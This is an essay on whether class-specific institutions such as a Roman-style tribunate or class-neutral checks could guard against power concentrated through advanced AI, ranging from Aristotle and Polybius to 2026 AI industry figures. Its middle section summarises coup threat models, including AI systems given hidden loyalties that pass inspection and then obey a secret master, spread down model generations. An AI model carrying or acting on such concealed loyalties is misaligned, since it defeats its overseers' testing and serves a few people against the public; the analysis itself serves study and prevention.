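# Constitutional safeguards against AI-enabled concentration of power, with and without class distinctions

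## Two ways a constitution can guard against a powerful few

A constitution sets out who may hold public power and what can stop them from misusing it. Most constitutions in force today rely on elections, courts and a separation of powers, which divides government among branches that can block one another. These constitutions give rich and poor citizens the same formal rights. Some older republics, most notably Rome, also had offices that only ordinary citizens could hold, and a number of political theorists want to bring such offices back because money has so much influence over elected governments. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most of the important work of running an economy, a government or an army, makes this debate more consequential.

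Suppose a company runs AI systems that do the work of several million people. They answer hospital telephones, write most of the country's software, assess loan applications and draft ministries' letters. The company cuts off a newspaper that has criticised it. A citizen who objects can vote for a party that promises to act, go to court, complain to a regulator or write to a member of parliament. The company's owner can use the same routes, with better lawyers, and the ministries could barely function for a week without the company's systems. If a government were in the company's place, with AI doing the work of its officials and soldiers, the citizen would have the same routes, but the government would run most of them. Which institution could make either one back down, and would it help to have one that the owner could not join?

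The case is invented, but serious writers share the worry behind it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and grants that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that part of the problem already exists, because a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of a system through which citizens read, deliberate and decide. Both fear power concentration, in which a small group gains control over economic or political decisions that others can no longer contest or reverse.

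### Class-specific and class-neutral institutions

A class-specific institution is a public body or office in which the law bars a named class, usually the wealthy, from membership or voting. In *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, Harting (2023) calls this rule the exclusion condition. It bars wealthy people and political elites from only some of the institutions that make binding decisions. Harting would keep parliaments and courts and add class-specific institutions alongside them.

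He discusses two proposals that show how the rule can work. The political theorist John McCormick would add a "People's Tribunate" to the United States Constitution. This body would draw its members by lot each year (a method called sortition) and exclude the wealthiest 10% of the population from the draw. McCormick's model is the Roman tribune of the plebs, an office closed to the hereditary nobility. Lawrence Hamilton, another theorist, would keep elections but give the least powerful groups the sole right to elect at least a quarter of the national parliament.

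A class-neutral institution, such as a parliament elected by universal suffrage or a constitutional court that hears rich and poor litigants under the same rules, gives every citizen the same formal rights regardless of wealth or birth. Harting distinguishes formal political equality, under which everyone has the same rights on paper, from substantive political equality, under which people have roughly equal influence and money does not decide the result. A class-neutral body provides formal equality by definition, but whether it comes close to substantive equality depends on the society around it. A class-specific body gives up some formal equality in the hope of gaining more substantive equality. Many egalitarians reject this trade outright because they think each person should have one vote in all circumstances.

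Harting concedes that there have been barely any experiments in contemporary politics with class-specific bodies that hold real authority, so nobody can yet say from modern experience whether the trade-off is worthwhile. He also concedes that excluding the wealthy from a body does not stop them from bribing its members. Such bribery would be a form of capture, in which an institution comes to serve the people it was meant to restrain, and the exclusion condition prevents only one way this can happen.

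Not every measure aimed at rich people or big companies is class-specific, though readers new to the subject often assume so. To tell the difference, it helps to ask what the owner in the example could no longer do once the measure passed.

An exclusion rule would bar a wealthy citizen from sitting in a certain body or voting for it, though she might still keep her whole fortune. A wealth tax would reduce her fortune, and a cap on campaign donations would limit how she could spend it on politics, but she could still stand for any office. Sitaraman (2016), in *The Puzzling Absence of Economic Power in Constitutional Theory*, makes the same distinction. He treats taxation and regulation as ways to prevent economic inequality before it turns into political influence, and giving economic classes countervailing powers inside the political process as a separate strategy.

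A rule for firms of a given kind can be class-neutral even if it is strict enough to cripple them. For example, a law might require every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, to report serious accidents, and identify these companies by computing power or revenue. The duty falls on the company, so if the owner sells her shares, the duty stays with the company and her rights as a citizen don't change. A firm owned by a pension fund for nurses would have the same duty.

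### The mixed constitution

The idea that social classes should hold separate shares of government goes back to ancient Greece. Its classical form is the mixed constitution, of which Aristotle and Polybius, the most important ancient writers on the subject, each explain a different half.

Aristotle, writing in Greece in the fourth century BC, observed that one man can be both a farmer and a soldier, but nobody can be both rich and poor. Rich and poor are therefore parts of a city in a stronger sense than trades are. Whichever part wins tends to set up a government for itself, either an oligarchy, which is rule by a wealthy few, or a democracy, which in his usage came close to rule by the poor. He proposed combining the two. Oligarchies fined rich men who missed jury service, while democracies paid poor men to come; a mixed city should do both, so that everyone attends. Oligarchies demanded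 a large property qualification for the assembly and democracies a small one or none, so a mixed city should set a middling one. It could also fill offices by election, which Greeks thought oligarchic because they associated democracy with choosing officials by lot, but let men without property stand.

Aristotle's name for this mixture is usually translated as "polity". He expected a well-made polity to last because no group within the city would want a different system, as Schofield (2026) explains in *Aristotle’s ‘Unmixed’ Middle Politeia and Athenian Democracy*. Schofield also argues that scholars usually conflate the polity with a separate idea of Aristotle's, a city where people of middling means have the most influence and neither the very rich nor the very poor can dominate. Aristotle described this city's social makeup but set out no rules about its offices, whereas the polity is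 a deliberate constitutional design. If Schofield is right, Aristotle had already distinguished the two designs that later constitution-makers would choose between.

Aristotle wrote mostly about sharing office. Polybius, a Greek historian who described the Roman republic in the second century BC, is the better guide to how one part of a state can block another. In *The Histories* (1923 translation), he thought that every simple form of government decays from within, as iron rusts. Kings give way to heirs who have known only luxury, and kingship turns into tyranny. The nobles who overthrow the tyrant leave power to sons who have never known hardship, and aristocracy turns into oligarchy. The people throw out the oligarchs, and democracy lasts until a new generation takes equality for granted. Rich men then start to buy support, the crowd learns to expect gifts, and violence follows until a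 new master appears.

Rome slowed this cycle, in his view, because three parts of the state each needed the others:

- The two consuls commanded the armies, but a consul in the field got no grain, clothing or pay without the senate's consent. The people could annul his peace terms, and he had to account to them when he left office.
- The senate controlled the treasury, but needed the people's confirmation to punish the gravest crimes. A single tribune could stop it from deciding a matter, or even from meeting.
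- The people passed laws, filled offices and decided on war, but a great many citizens had a stake in public contracts for buildings, mines and harbours, and the senate could ease or ruin those contracts. Senators also judged most of the large civil suits.

Polybius concluded that no part of Rome's government could dominate the others for long, because they would thwart it. He still expected the arrangement to end and Rome to decline, as other states had.

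Later summaries make the connection to economic class sound clearer than it is. Sitaraman describes mixed government as a tradition built on the insight that economic classes will oppress each other unless each can check the other. That fits Aristotle well, but the parts of government that check each other in Polybius are organs, and his "people" include the men who bought the mining contracts, some of whom can hardly have been poor. His account is good evidence that ancient writers understood mutual vetoes. Its only evidence that excluding the upper class from an office protects everyone else is the tribunes, whom he mentions briefly.

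Niccolò Machiavelli's draft constitution for Florence, written around 1520, is a later version with explicit class distinctions. According to *Republican Constitutionalism* (Vergara, 2022), it sorted citizens into the most important, the middle and the lowest, and tried to give each group something. The ambitious would get elite councils in which to win glory. The common people would get back their Great Council and gain a new office of provosts, who would take turns living in the palace alongside the city's governors, watch them at work, and appeal decisions that went against the common good.

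### Why class dropped out of the text

The constitutions of the late eighteenth century mostly stopped naming classes in this way. Vergara traces the change to the revolutions, because declaring citizens equal blurred the old legal line between the few and the many and made it hard for a constitution to assign a chamber to each. The United States also had no titled nobility to put in an upper house. James Madison, a leading framer of the federal Constitution, could defend it partly by pointing out that it set no wealth or birth qualification for elected office. Sitaraman cites historians who say that Madison and Thomas Jefferson expected a country of small farmers with plenty of land, where the gap between rich and poor would stay narrow.

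A less flattering explanation is that the American framers, as Sitaraman notes, feared too much democracy and built in several devices to keep ordinary people from controlling the government. Vergara goes further and argues that equal procedures gave rule by the few a democratic justification it had lacked. This explanation is compatible with the more flattering one. Equal citizenship was a gain for people whom the law had ranked as inferiors, but it also left constitutions without terms for singling out the rich as a group that needed watching.

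The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician of the French Revolution, noticed the loss at the time. He thought the American separation of powers was a complicated machine that hid a second system of rule by intrigue and corruption. His draft constitution of 1793, in Vergara's account, would have set up local assemblies of 450 to 900 citizens across France. Any resident who gathered fifty signatures could have had his assembly review a law, and a demand that spread through enough assemblies would have bound the legislature or brought it down. France never put the plan into effect, but it is still an important case because it shows that a constitution can be designed to give ordinary people a power outside the government without excluding the rich.

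Many writers now use labels for the two traditions that come from Ganesh Sitaraman, an American law professor. In *Economic Structure and Constitutional Structure* (2016), he calls constitutions that build economic classes into the structure of government "class-warfare constitutions", and those that leave class out on the assumption that society is fairly equal "middle-class constitutions". The term "class warfare" is slightly misleading, since these designs were meant to keep the peace between classes that their authors expected to quarrel. Sitaraman's labels apply to whole constitutions, while "class-specific" and "class-neutral" describe single institutions. McCormick's tribunate, for example, would be a class-specific body inside an otherwise middle-class constitution.

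### Domination

People on several sides of this debate call themselves republicans, in the old sense of a tradition of thought about free states. They share an idea of the wrong a powerful few can do, which they call domination. A person is dominated when someone holds power over them that they cannot contest, even if the holder uses it kindly. The standard example is a slave with a gentle master. The slave may go years without hearing a harsh word, but he knows that every comfort he has depends on the master's mood.

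On the republican view, interference need not be domination. A judge who fines a driver interferes with her, but she can appeal, the judge must apply a public law, and voters can get the law changed. The AI company in the example might interfere with nobody, charge low prices and treat its critics well, but it would still dominate the country if no court, regulator or election could make it act otherwise.

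The second case is harmful even while the owner treats people well. Her good treatment lasts only as long as her goodwill, or until she sells. In the meantime, people who depend on her may avoid opposing her. Polybius observed that Romans with contracts and lawsuits at stake were very reluctant to resist the senate. The senate did not need to punish them, because they could work out for themselves what it might do.

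Writers who agree about domination can still disagree about which institutions prevent it. Vergara contrasts the "contestatory" democracy of Philip Pettit, probably the best-known republican philosopher now writing, with McCormick's "tribunician" democracy. Harting counts Pettit among those who would rather improve the standard institutions than add exclusionary ones.

### The positions and the disputes

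Four positions cover most of the ground:

- **Offices closed to the wealthy.** Ordinary citizens need some binding powers that the rich cannot hold. McCormick and Harting argue for this, and Harting adds that such offices should work towards ending the class divisions that justify them.
- **Citizen bodies open to everyone.** The people need a power of their own outside the government, but no class should be shut out of it. Condorcet's assemblies are the model.
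- **Class-neutral checks.** Elections, courts and divided government, kept in good repair, can restrain any faction, including the owners of AI.
- **Widely spread wealth.** Class-neutral checks work only where no group is vastly richer than the rest, so the distribution of wealth is itself a constitutional matter. This is Sitaraman's position.

They part on four questions:

- Does wealth already get around class-neutral checks?
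- What makes the powerful obey any institution once AI can replace the officials and soldiers who carry out its orders?
- Whom would a class-specific rule have to exclude in an economy where power may come from controlling AI systems and not only from personal wealth?
- Can public institutions of either sort learn enough about AI, and act soon enough, to matter?

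## How advanced AI could concentrate economic and political power

How well any of these institutions would work depends on how a small group might come to dominate a country in the first place. Writers on the subject describe coups, monopolies and slow political decay, but most of their accounts run through the same steps:

1. AI takes over work that used to need the cooperation of many people.
2. A few people control the AI that does this work, because they own it, command it or have secretly trained it to serve them.
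3. They turn this control into political power, by force, with money or by shaping what other people know.
4. Everyone else finds that striking, refusing orders, protesting and voting no longer have much effect.

A safeguard could work at any of these steps, but one that takes effect only at the fourth has to rely on people who have already lost most of their leverage.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

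Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and a working population. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper examines what would happen if AI removed this dependence. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and so are far more capable than any available when it was published. It argues that such systems would make coups much easier, even in established democracies, for three reasons.

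An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people would push for systems that follow the law. But leaders have the authority and the motive to ask for obedience, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The robots will then sometimes obey illegal orders from the head of state.

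AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would pass its tests and do its job until the person it secretly served told it to act. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has already replaced the engineers with obedient AI. This person could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, until some of these systems were running military equipment. In small demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. Forethought concedes that this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect in 2025, and that detection methods will improve too.

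A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. The number of leading developers may shrink because training costs rise, because one developer uses AI to speed up its research and leaves the others behind, or because a government merges the projects for security. Access may also narrow inside each developer, as AI replaces the researchers who now need the best models for their daily work. A leader with exclusive access could use these systems to develop weapons in secret or look for gaps in the constitution, even if the army were still made up of human soldiers.

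These dangers compound because an obedient AI workforce is the easiest tool for planting hidden loyalties, which inspectors with weaker AI would struggle to find. A plotter also would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought's case rests on mechanisms and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup. A hidden loyalty that survives military testing probably requires a developer far ahead of its inspectors. An army of obedient machines requires capable robots and badly drafted rules about whose orders take priority, and governments often draft rules badly. This second route seems more plausible, and it is open to heads of government more than to billionaires. Forethought's remedies, which include audits for hidden loyalties and buying military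 AI from several suppliers, all apply regardless of class.

### From market power to political power

Carvalho describes a future in which AI could concentrate power without anyone planning a coup. He expects three processes to amplify AI's effects: economic concentration that turns into political power, the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions, and a collapse in human productivity.

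If the best AI stays expensive to build and depends on trade secrets, a few companies will supply a large part of the world's cognitive labour, because they can sell software anywhere without moving their operations. The United States government, afraid of falling behind China and in need of growth, will exempt these companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their secrets. The companies can then use cheap capital to buy their suppliers and customers.

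AI suppliers can also exploit firms that depend on them. If an accounting firm dismisses its junior staff and rebuilds its work around one AI supplier, it cannot easily go back, so the supplier can raise its prices until it takes most of the firm's profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It gets worse if the few suppliers act together, because the firm's only alternative is then an inferior model that leaves it behind its competitors.

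This economic power becomes political in familiar ways, such as lobbying and donations, but also through taxation, which is less familiar. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If AI displaced many workers, this revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare payments. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal with the AI companies, which would pay more of the tax and gain a say over what it funds.

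AI companies could also refuse service to a critic, a rival firm or a whole country. For a country, the effect would be like a national strike by its AI workers. The companies might not need to do this openly, because a customer would find it hard to notice, and harder to prove, that its AI agents had become slightly worse than everyone else's.

Carvalho's second process would weaken the reasons the rich have had to accept democracy. In his account, European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power to avoid riots and strikes, and supported public education and healthcare because industry needed capable workers. AI and robots could remove this mutual dependence between classes, and AI surveillance could make revolt less likely. The elite would then have less reason to keep paying for schools, let alone for a basic income for people without jobs. Breaking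 up monopolies would not prevent this, because it could happen even if hundreds of companies sold AI.

The historical part of this argument is open to dispute. Carvalho acknowledges that competition among elites also played a role. If politicians extended rights partly to compete for supporters, AI would not remove that motive as long as votes still decided who governed.

Carvalho's third process would weaken ordinary people further. Those who expect to lose out to AI may put less effort into learning difficult skills, and they will have fewer successful people to learn from. AI would then overtake them sooner than it would through its own progress alone. The worry is reasonable, but he presents it as part of a worst case, and it is hard to know how strong the effect would be.

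### How the losses reinforce one another

Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought authors, later connected these routes in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She describes three processes that reinforce each other: some people use AI to seize control of institutions, others become rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions, and "epistemic interference" damages most people's ability to find out what is happening and act together.

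She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex. The United States government has merged the country's AI projects under a council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which come from Apex or that rival, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's economic position gives it a place in government, which lets it influence what people know, and that influence protects its economic position.

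Hadshar added in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that a billionaire today can't turn money into work without limit, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and become hard to coordinate in very large organisations. Someone with enough computing power could make more copies of an AI worker, so wealth would buy power more directly than it does now, and that power would help protect the wealth.

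She does not expect a country like the United States to take away the vote, and every election in her scenario could be free of fraud. In it, parties use biased AI to help choose candidates, who then compete to offer the best handouts to a population without jobs. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe.

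Hadshar accepts that almost everybody would lose from such a change, including most people who are rich or powerful today, and counts this as a reason for optimism. But people would have to notice the danger in time and coordinate against it, and the same changes could make both harder.

Some of this damage does not require advanced AI. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of public comments on a government agency's proposal. Officials have long treated a fluent, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its author cares about the subject. Once AI helps everyone write such letters, officials can misread public opinion even if every letter is honest. The economic routes to extreme concentration are less certain, and Hadshar herself calls them "quite speculative".

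### Company leaders, heads of government and owners of capital

In these accounts, "the few" can refer to different groups. Company leaders decide how AI systems are built and who may use them. Heads of government have legal authority to command soldiers and officials, whether or not they are rich. Owners of capital, including shareholders, landlords and people with large pensions, may receive much of the income from AI without being able to direct any AI system.

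Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 for a share sale that separates owning the company from running it. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. A pension fund that buys ordinary shares will have a claim on future profits but very little control.

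Each safeguard constrains some of these people more than others. Excluding the wealthiest tenth of citizens from a tribunate would keep out large owners of capital and most leaders of AI companies, but not a president with modest savings, unless the rule also excluded political elites, as Harting's does. An audit for hidden loyalties can constrain company leaders but would not limit a landlord's growing share of national income. A court that can block unlawful orders is mainly useful against a head of government.

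A safeguard against one group seizing power may help another group seize it. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to disable its AI systems if a government tries to use them to seize power. An audit that stops companies from planting hidden loyalties would also remove this check on the government. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but may make a coup by officials easier.

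Owners of capital also disagree among themselves. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which each "oligarch" owns the modern way of producing one good. People buy necessities first and luxuries when they can afford them. AI replaces all skilled workers, so the middle class that bought the luxuries disappears.

The owners' interests then diverge. Suppose, for example, that every worker earns 10, and each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Workers can afford only the first ten goods, so the owner of the twelfth has no customers. A tax of one third on profits, shared equally among the workers, would raise each worker's income to 12, enough to buy the twelfth good too. The owner of the twelfth good therefore wants the tax, while the owner of the fifth, who already sells to everyone, does not.

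Saint-Paul finds that when the oligarchs compete by lobbying, the producers of necessities can outbid the others and prevent any redistribution. He assumes that oligarchs hold political power, so the model can't show whether AI would give it to them. But it is a useful warning against treating the rich as a single bloc, and it suggests that ordinary people might sometimes find allies among them.

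### How concentrated AI was in late 2026

Very few organisations could match what the largest technology companies now spend to compete. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, much of it on chips and data centres.

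Anthropic's revenue has also grown quickly, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than half of the Fortune 500 had each spent at least $100,000 with the company over the previous year. Its agreements for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost as much as $807 billion over the next ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The total could be lower because some of the agreements are conditional.

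There are also early signs of the feedback loop that Forethought fears, in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings and people still supervised the work, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Claude could do alone, but the increase is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

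Other evidence suggests that power over AI is still fairly dispersed, since the lead changes hands often. In early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index of model performance, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model led alone. But the lead moves among only a few companies. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a prominent test of scientific knowledge.

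Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that such models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A gap this small makes it hard for any company to impose extortionate terms on its customers today. If AI began to speed up its own development, however, a four-month gap could mean a very large difference in ability. The estimate also covers only models that outsiders can test, and developers use some models internally for months before releasing them.

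Most firms have been slow to adopt AI, and those that barely use it do not yet depend on the companies that sell it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, but that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

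The technology giants also depend on outside funding. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Investors responded by selling. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a single day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). A company that needs lenders and shareholders must still persuade them, although they care about returns and not necessarily about democracy.

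The figures show both concentrated investment and intense competition. No company yet earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to a 2025 estimate by 80,000 Hours, so the extreme outcomes would require much more capable AI and a large change from present conditions.

### Would competition and cheap AI prevent it?

Sceptics think competition will keep AI cheap and spread it widely before a few people can use it to dominate everyone else. Carvalho takes this possibility seriously, and thought it had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that seemed to match leading American ones at much lower cost. If small organisations could run human-level AI on their own computers, a threat to cut off a newspaper or a country from AI would have little force.

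Cheap AI could also help newcomers in other industries. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that start-ups could use AI agents to run operations that once needed a large staff, and so challenge established companies more easily. 80,000 Hours also gives political reasons to doubt that AI will concentrate power. It argues that voters, journalists and existing elites will try hard to keep the power they have, and that people who want to seize power might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

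Carvalho replies that running advanced AI may take a great deal of computing power even if training it becomes cheap, and that profits could move from the companies that build models to the ones that sell products based on them. In the late 1990s, people expected Cisco and other suppliers of internet equipment to make the biggest profits from the internet, but platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon made them instead.

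Even if the sceptics are right about competition, and AI becomes so cheap that nobody can make much money from selling it, employers would still use it to replace workers where they could. Income would then move from wages to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, machines and established businesses. Customers would gain from lower prices, but people who lived mainly on their wages might lose more than they gained.

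Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose model Dorrell describes, find that wages collapse if AI eventually automates every task that people can do, and may collapse sooner if automation outpaces investment in new equipment. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund used data on British households and found that the highest earners stood to gain most from higher returns on capital, because they owned the most wealth and relied least on wages. An earlier study by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises, also found that automation can increase wealth inequality as capital owners take a larger share of the gains.

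None of this is inevitable. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may keep rising forever if automation is slow enough. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Dorrell also cites, notes that people may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists even when AI could do the work. Saint-Paul notes the usual argument that high returns encourage people to build more capital, which should eventually raise wages again. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes who will receive the gains as a hard economic question, because the answer depends on how buyers and sellers respond in several markets at once. Early data are mixed. *Agentic Inequality* cites studies from 2025 which found that hiring for junior jobs fell in the industries most exposed to AI, while employment of senior workers held steady or grew. The labour market as a whole stayed relatively stable in those studies.

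The sceptics have a good case that one company will not inevitably dominate the economy. Their case is weaker against the risk that a head of government could use obedient machines to concentrate power, because a government can buy such machines even when suppliers compete fiercely. Competition between AI companies also does not determine how income is divided between workers and owners.

The harm from AI may also depend on how unequal a country already is. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that America in the 1950s and 1960s, with its steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, would very likely have contained much of that harm. He expects worse in America today because a handful of billionaires already have enormous wealth and political influence.

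## The Roman tribunate as a safeguard reserved for ordinary citizens

For more than 400 years, Rome barred its upper class, the patricians, from serving as tribunes of the plebs. The tribunate is McCormick's model and the main historical evidence on whether such an office works. The patricians were a small group of families with inherited privileges, and all other citizens were plebeians. Wealth did not affect eligibility, so a rich plebeian could be a tribune but a poor patrician could not.

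### What a tribune could do

A tribune commanded no troops. His power began with an oath in which the plebeians swore to defend their tribunes, violently if necessary, and in time all Romans accepted that nobody could lawfully use force against one. Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, a series of essays on how the Republic worked, traces most of the tribunes' blocking powers to this inviolability. If a consul's attendants came to arrest a citizen, a tribune could stop them by stepping in front of him, because they could not lawfully push the tribune aside.

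Romans called this protection *auxilium*, or aid, and any citizen could ask for it. The tribunes kept a station in a hall near the Forum, where they could watch the magistrates at work. A single tribune could also veto a magistrate's action, a decree of the senate or a bill, though he had to object to a bill before the voters divided into their groups. He could not cancel a law the people had already passed.

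Tribunes could also take the initiative. They imposed fines, prosecuted officials for treason (which sometimes included extreme incompetence) and proposed laws. *The democratic institutions of the Roman Republic* (Matsusaka, 2025) recounts that they imprisoned both consuls in 138 BC for drafting soldiers too aggressively. The famous tribunes were lawmakers, but Devereaux thinks most spent their year in office blocking actions, and ancient writers seldom recorded their names.

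From the 450s BC, the plebeian assembly elected ten tribunes to one-year terms. Patricians could not attend this assembly. It voted by district, with one vote for each of Rome's 35 "tribes", and could only accept or reject what a tribune put before it. Few people took part. By one estimate that Devereaux cites, the usual meeting place held about 3,600 people, while Rome had more than 300,000 eligible voters, most of them outside the city. Those who could afford the journey and a day off work probably had more than their share of influence.

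The tribunes' powers also stopped at the city's sacred boundary, so they could do little to restrain a general in the field. Matsusaka thinks, however, that they sometimes used the veto outside the boundary.

### How the plebeians won the office

According to tradition, many plebeian soldiers in 494 BC owed money that they could not repay. Instead of helping them, the senate ordered the army out of Rome on the pretext of a new war. Livy reports in *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome written more than four centuries later, that the soldiers first thought of killing the consuls to free themselves from their oath of obedience. When they learned that a crime could not release them from a religious duty, they marched to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from Rome, and set up camp.

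The senate needed soldiers because Rome's neighbours were threatening war, so it negotiated with the plebeians. Under the settlement Livy describes, the plebeians gained inviolable officers of their own who could protect them against the consuls, and no patrician could hold the post.

The plebeians are said to have withdrawn again in 449 BC, after a board of ten men had replaced the usual magistrates and ruled as tyrants, and this withdrawal restored the tribunate. In 287 BC, with debt again the grievance, they left for the Janiculum, a hill across the river. Quintus Hortensius, appointed dictator for the emergency, brought them back and passed a law that made the plebeian assembly's decisions binding on all citizens, including patricians, who could not attend the assembly. Until then, its decisions had bound only plebeians.

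Historians generally accept the law of 287 BC as historical but doubt much of the earlier story. Ancient writers disagreed about whether the plebeians first withdrew to the Sacred Mount or to the Aventine, a hill just outside the old city boundary, and whether they first elected two tribunes or five. *The Origins of the Tribunate of the Plebs* (Smith, 2015) links the conflicting versions to a deeper dispute about who the plebs were.

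Koptev (2018), in *The Making of Plebeian Secessions in Roman Historiography*, goes much further. He points out that the soldiers of 494 BC complained about debt but obtained a new office that had no power to release debtors. He also doubts the withdrawals that Livy reports for 385 and 342 BC, and notes that Livy's sources gave contradictory accounts of the second. Koptev suspects that later historians, who knew the struggles over land and poverty of the late second century BC, read them back into thin early records. On his theory, the "withdrawals" were originally a yearly religious festival and the departure of settlers for new colonies.

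His doubts are more convincing than his alternative. Even the mismatch between grievance and result is weak evidence, because people who strike over one thing often settle for another. The exact dates and the dramatic scenes are still too uncertain to rely on. It is reasonably safe to say that the plebeians obtained their own officers early in the Republic, and that later Romans believed the patricians gave way because they needed plebeian soldiers to fight, a dependence that a government with an army of machines would not have.

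### Machiavelli's argument

In his *Discourses* on Livy, written in the 1510s, Machiavelli argued that the quarrels between Rome's nobles and its people had made the city free, though many earlier writers thought they had weakened it. Every republic, he wrote, contains the great, who want to dominate, and the people, who want not to be dominated. He credited the conflict between them with producing Rome's laws in favour of liberty, including those that created the tribunes. He added that in the three centuries before the Gracchi the conflict had led to few exiles and very little bloodshed, so critics were wrong to pay more attention to the shouting than to the laws that resulted.

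Machiavelli then asked which group should guard a republic's liberty. The people seemed safer to him because they had less desire to take it away. He acknowledged that Sparta and Venice had trusted their nobles with the task and had stayed free for longer than Rome. He also considered the argument that a share in power may satisfy ambitious nobles, while the Roman people, once they had tribunes, demanded one consulship, then both, then the other high offices. He replied that those who already have a lot feel secure only when they are gaining more, and have greater means to do harm. Their arrogance also makes other people want the same wealth and honours.

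Machiavelli thought Rome could have had liberty without the turmoil, but only by keeping its common people out of the army, as Venice did, or by refusing to admit foreigners, as Sparta did. Rome would then have been quieter but too weak to expand, and he doubted that any state could count on being left alone. His claim here, that a state must put up with its people's demands if it needs them as soldiers, is narrower than the slogan that conflict produces liberty.

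An obvious objection to his view of the people is that Roman plebeians served in armies that conquered most of the Mediterranean, so their dislike of domination did not extend to foreigners. The argument is more plausible if it concerns people's positions inside a republic, because those with little power have less chance of taking over and more reason to fear those who might.

In *Machiavellian Democracy*, McCormick argues that Machiavelli's "great" were a group that newly rich commoners were always joining, not a closed hereditary caste, and that the group's wealth was central to the harm it could do. McCormick's main evidence is Machiavelli's remark that Roman nobles gave up offices without much fuss but were extremely stubborn in defending their property. If McCormick is right, Machiavelli's argument supports excluding the rich and powerful, whereas the Roman rule excluded people by birth.

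### The veto of 133 BC

The best-known veto in Roman history came from a tribune who sided with the rich. Wealthy Romans had taken over much of the state's land. An old law limited each person to 500 *iugera*, about 310 acres, but the wealthy had evaded it by renting under false names. This account comes from Plutarch's *The Life of Tiberius Gracchus* (1921 translation). He wrote it more than two centuries after the events, and it plainly favours Tiberius, the reformer.

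Tiberius Gracchus, one of the tribunes for 133 BC, proposed that landowners give up the land they held illegally, in return for its value, so that poor citizens could have it. The landowners could not beat him in public debate, so they turned to another tribune, Marcus Octavius, a friend of Tiberius who also held a great deal of public land. Octavius vetoed the bill, and one veto was enough to stop it whatever the majority wanted.

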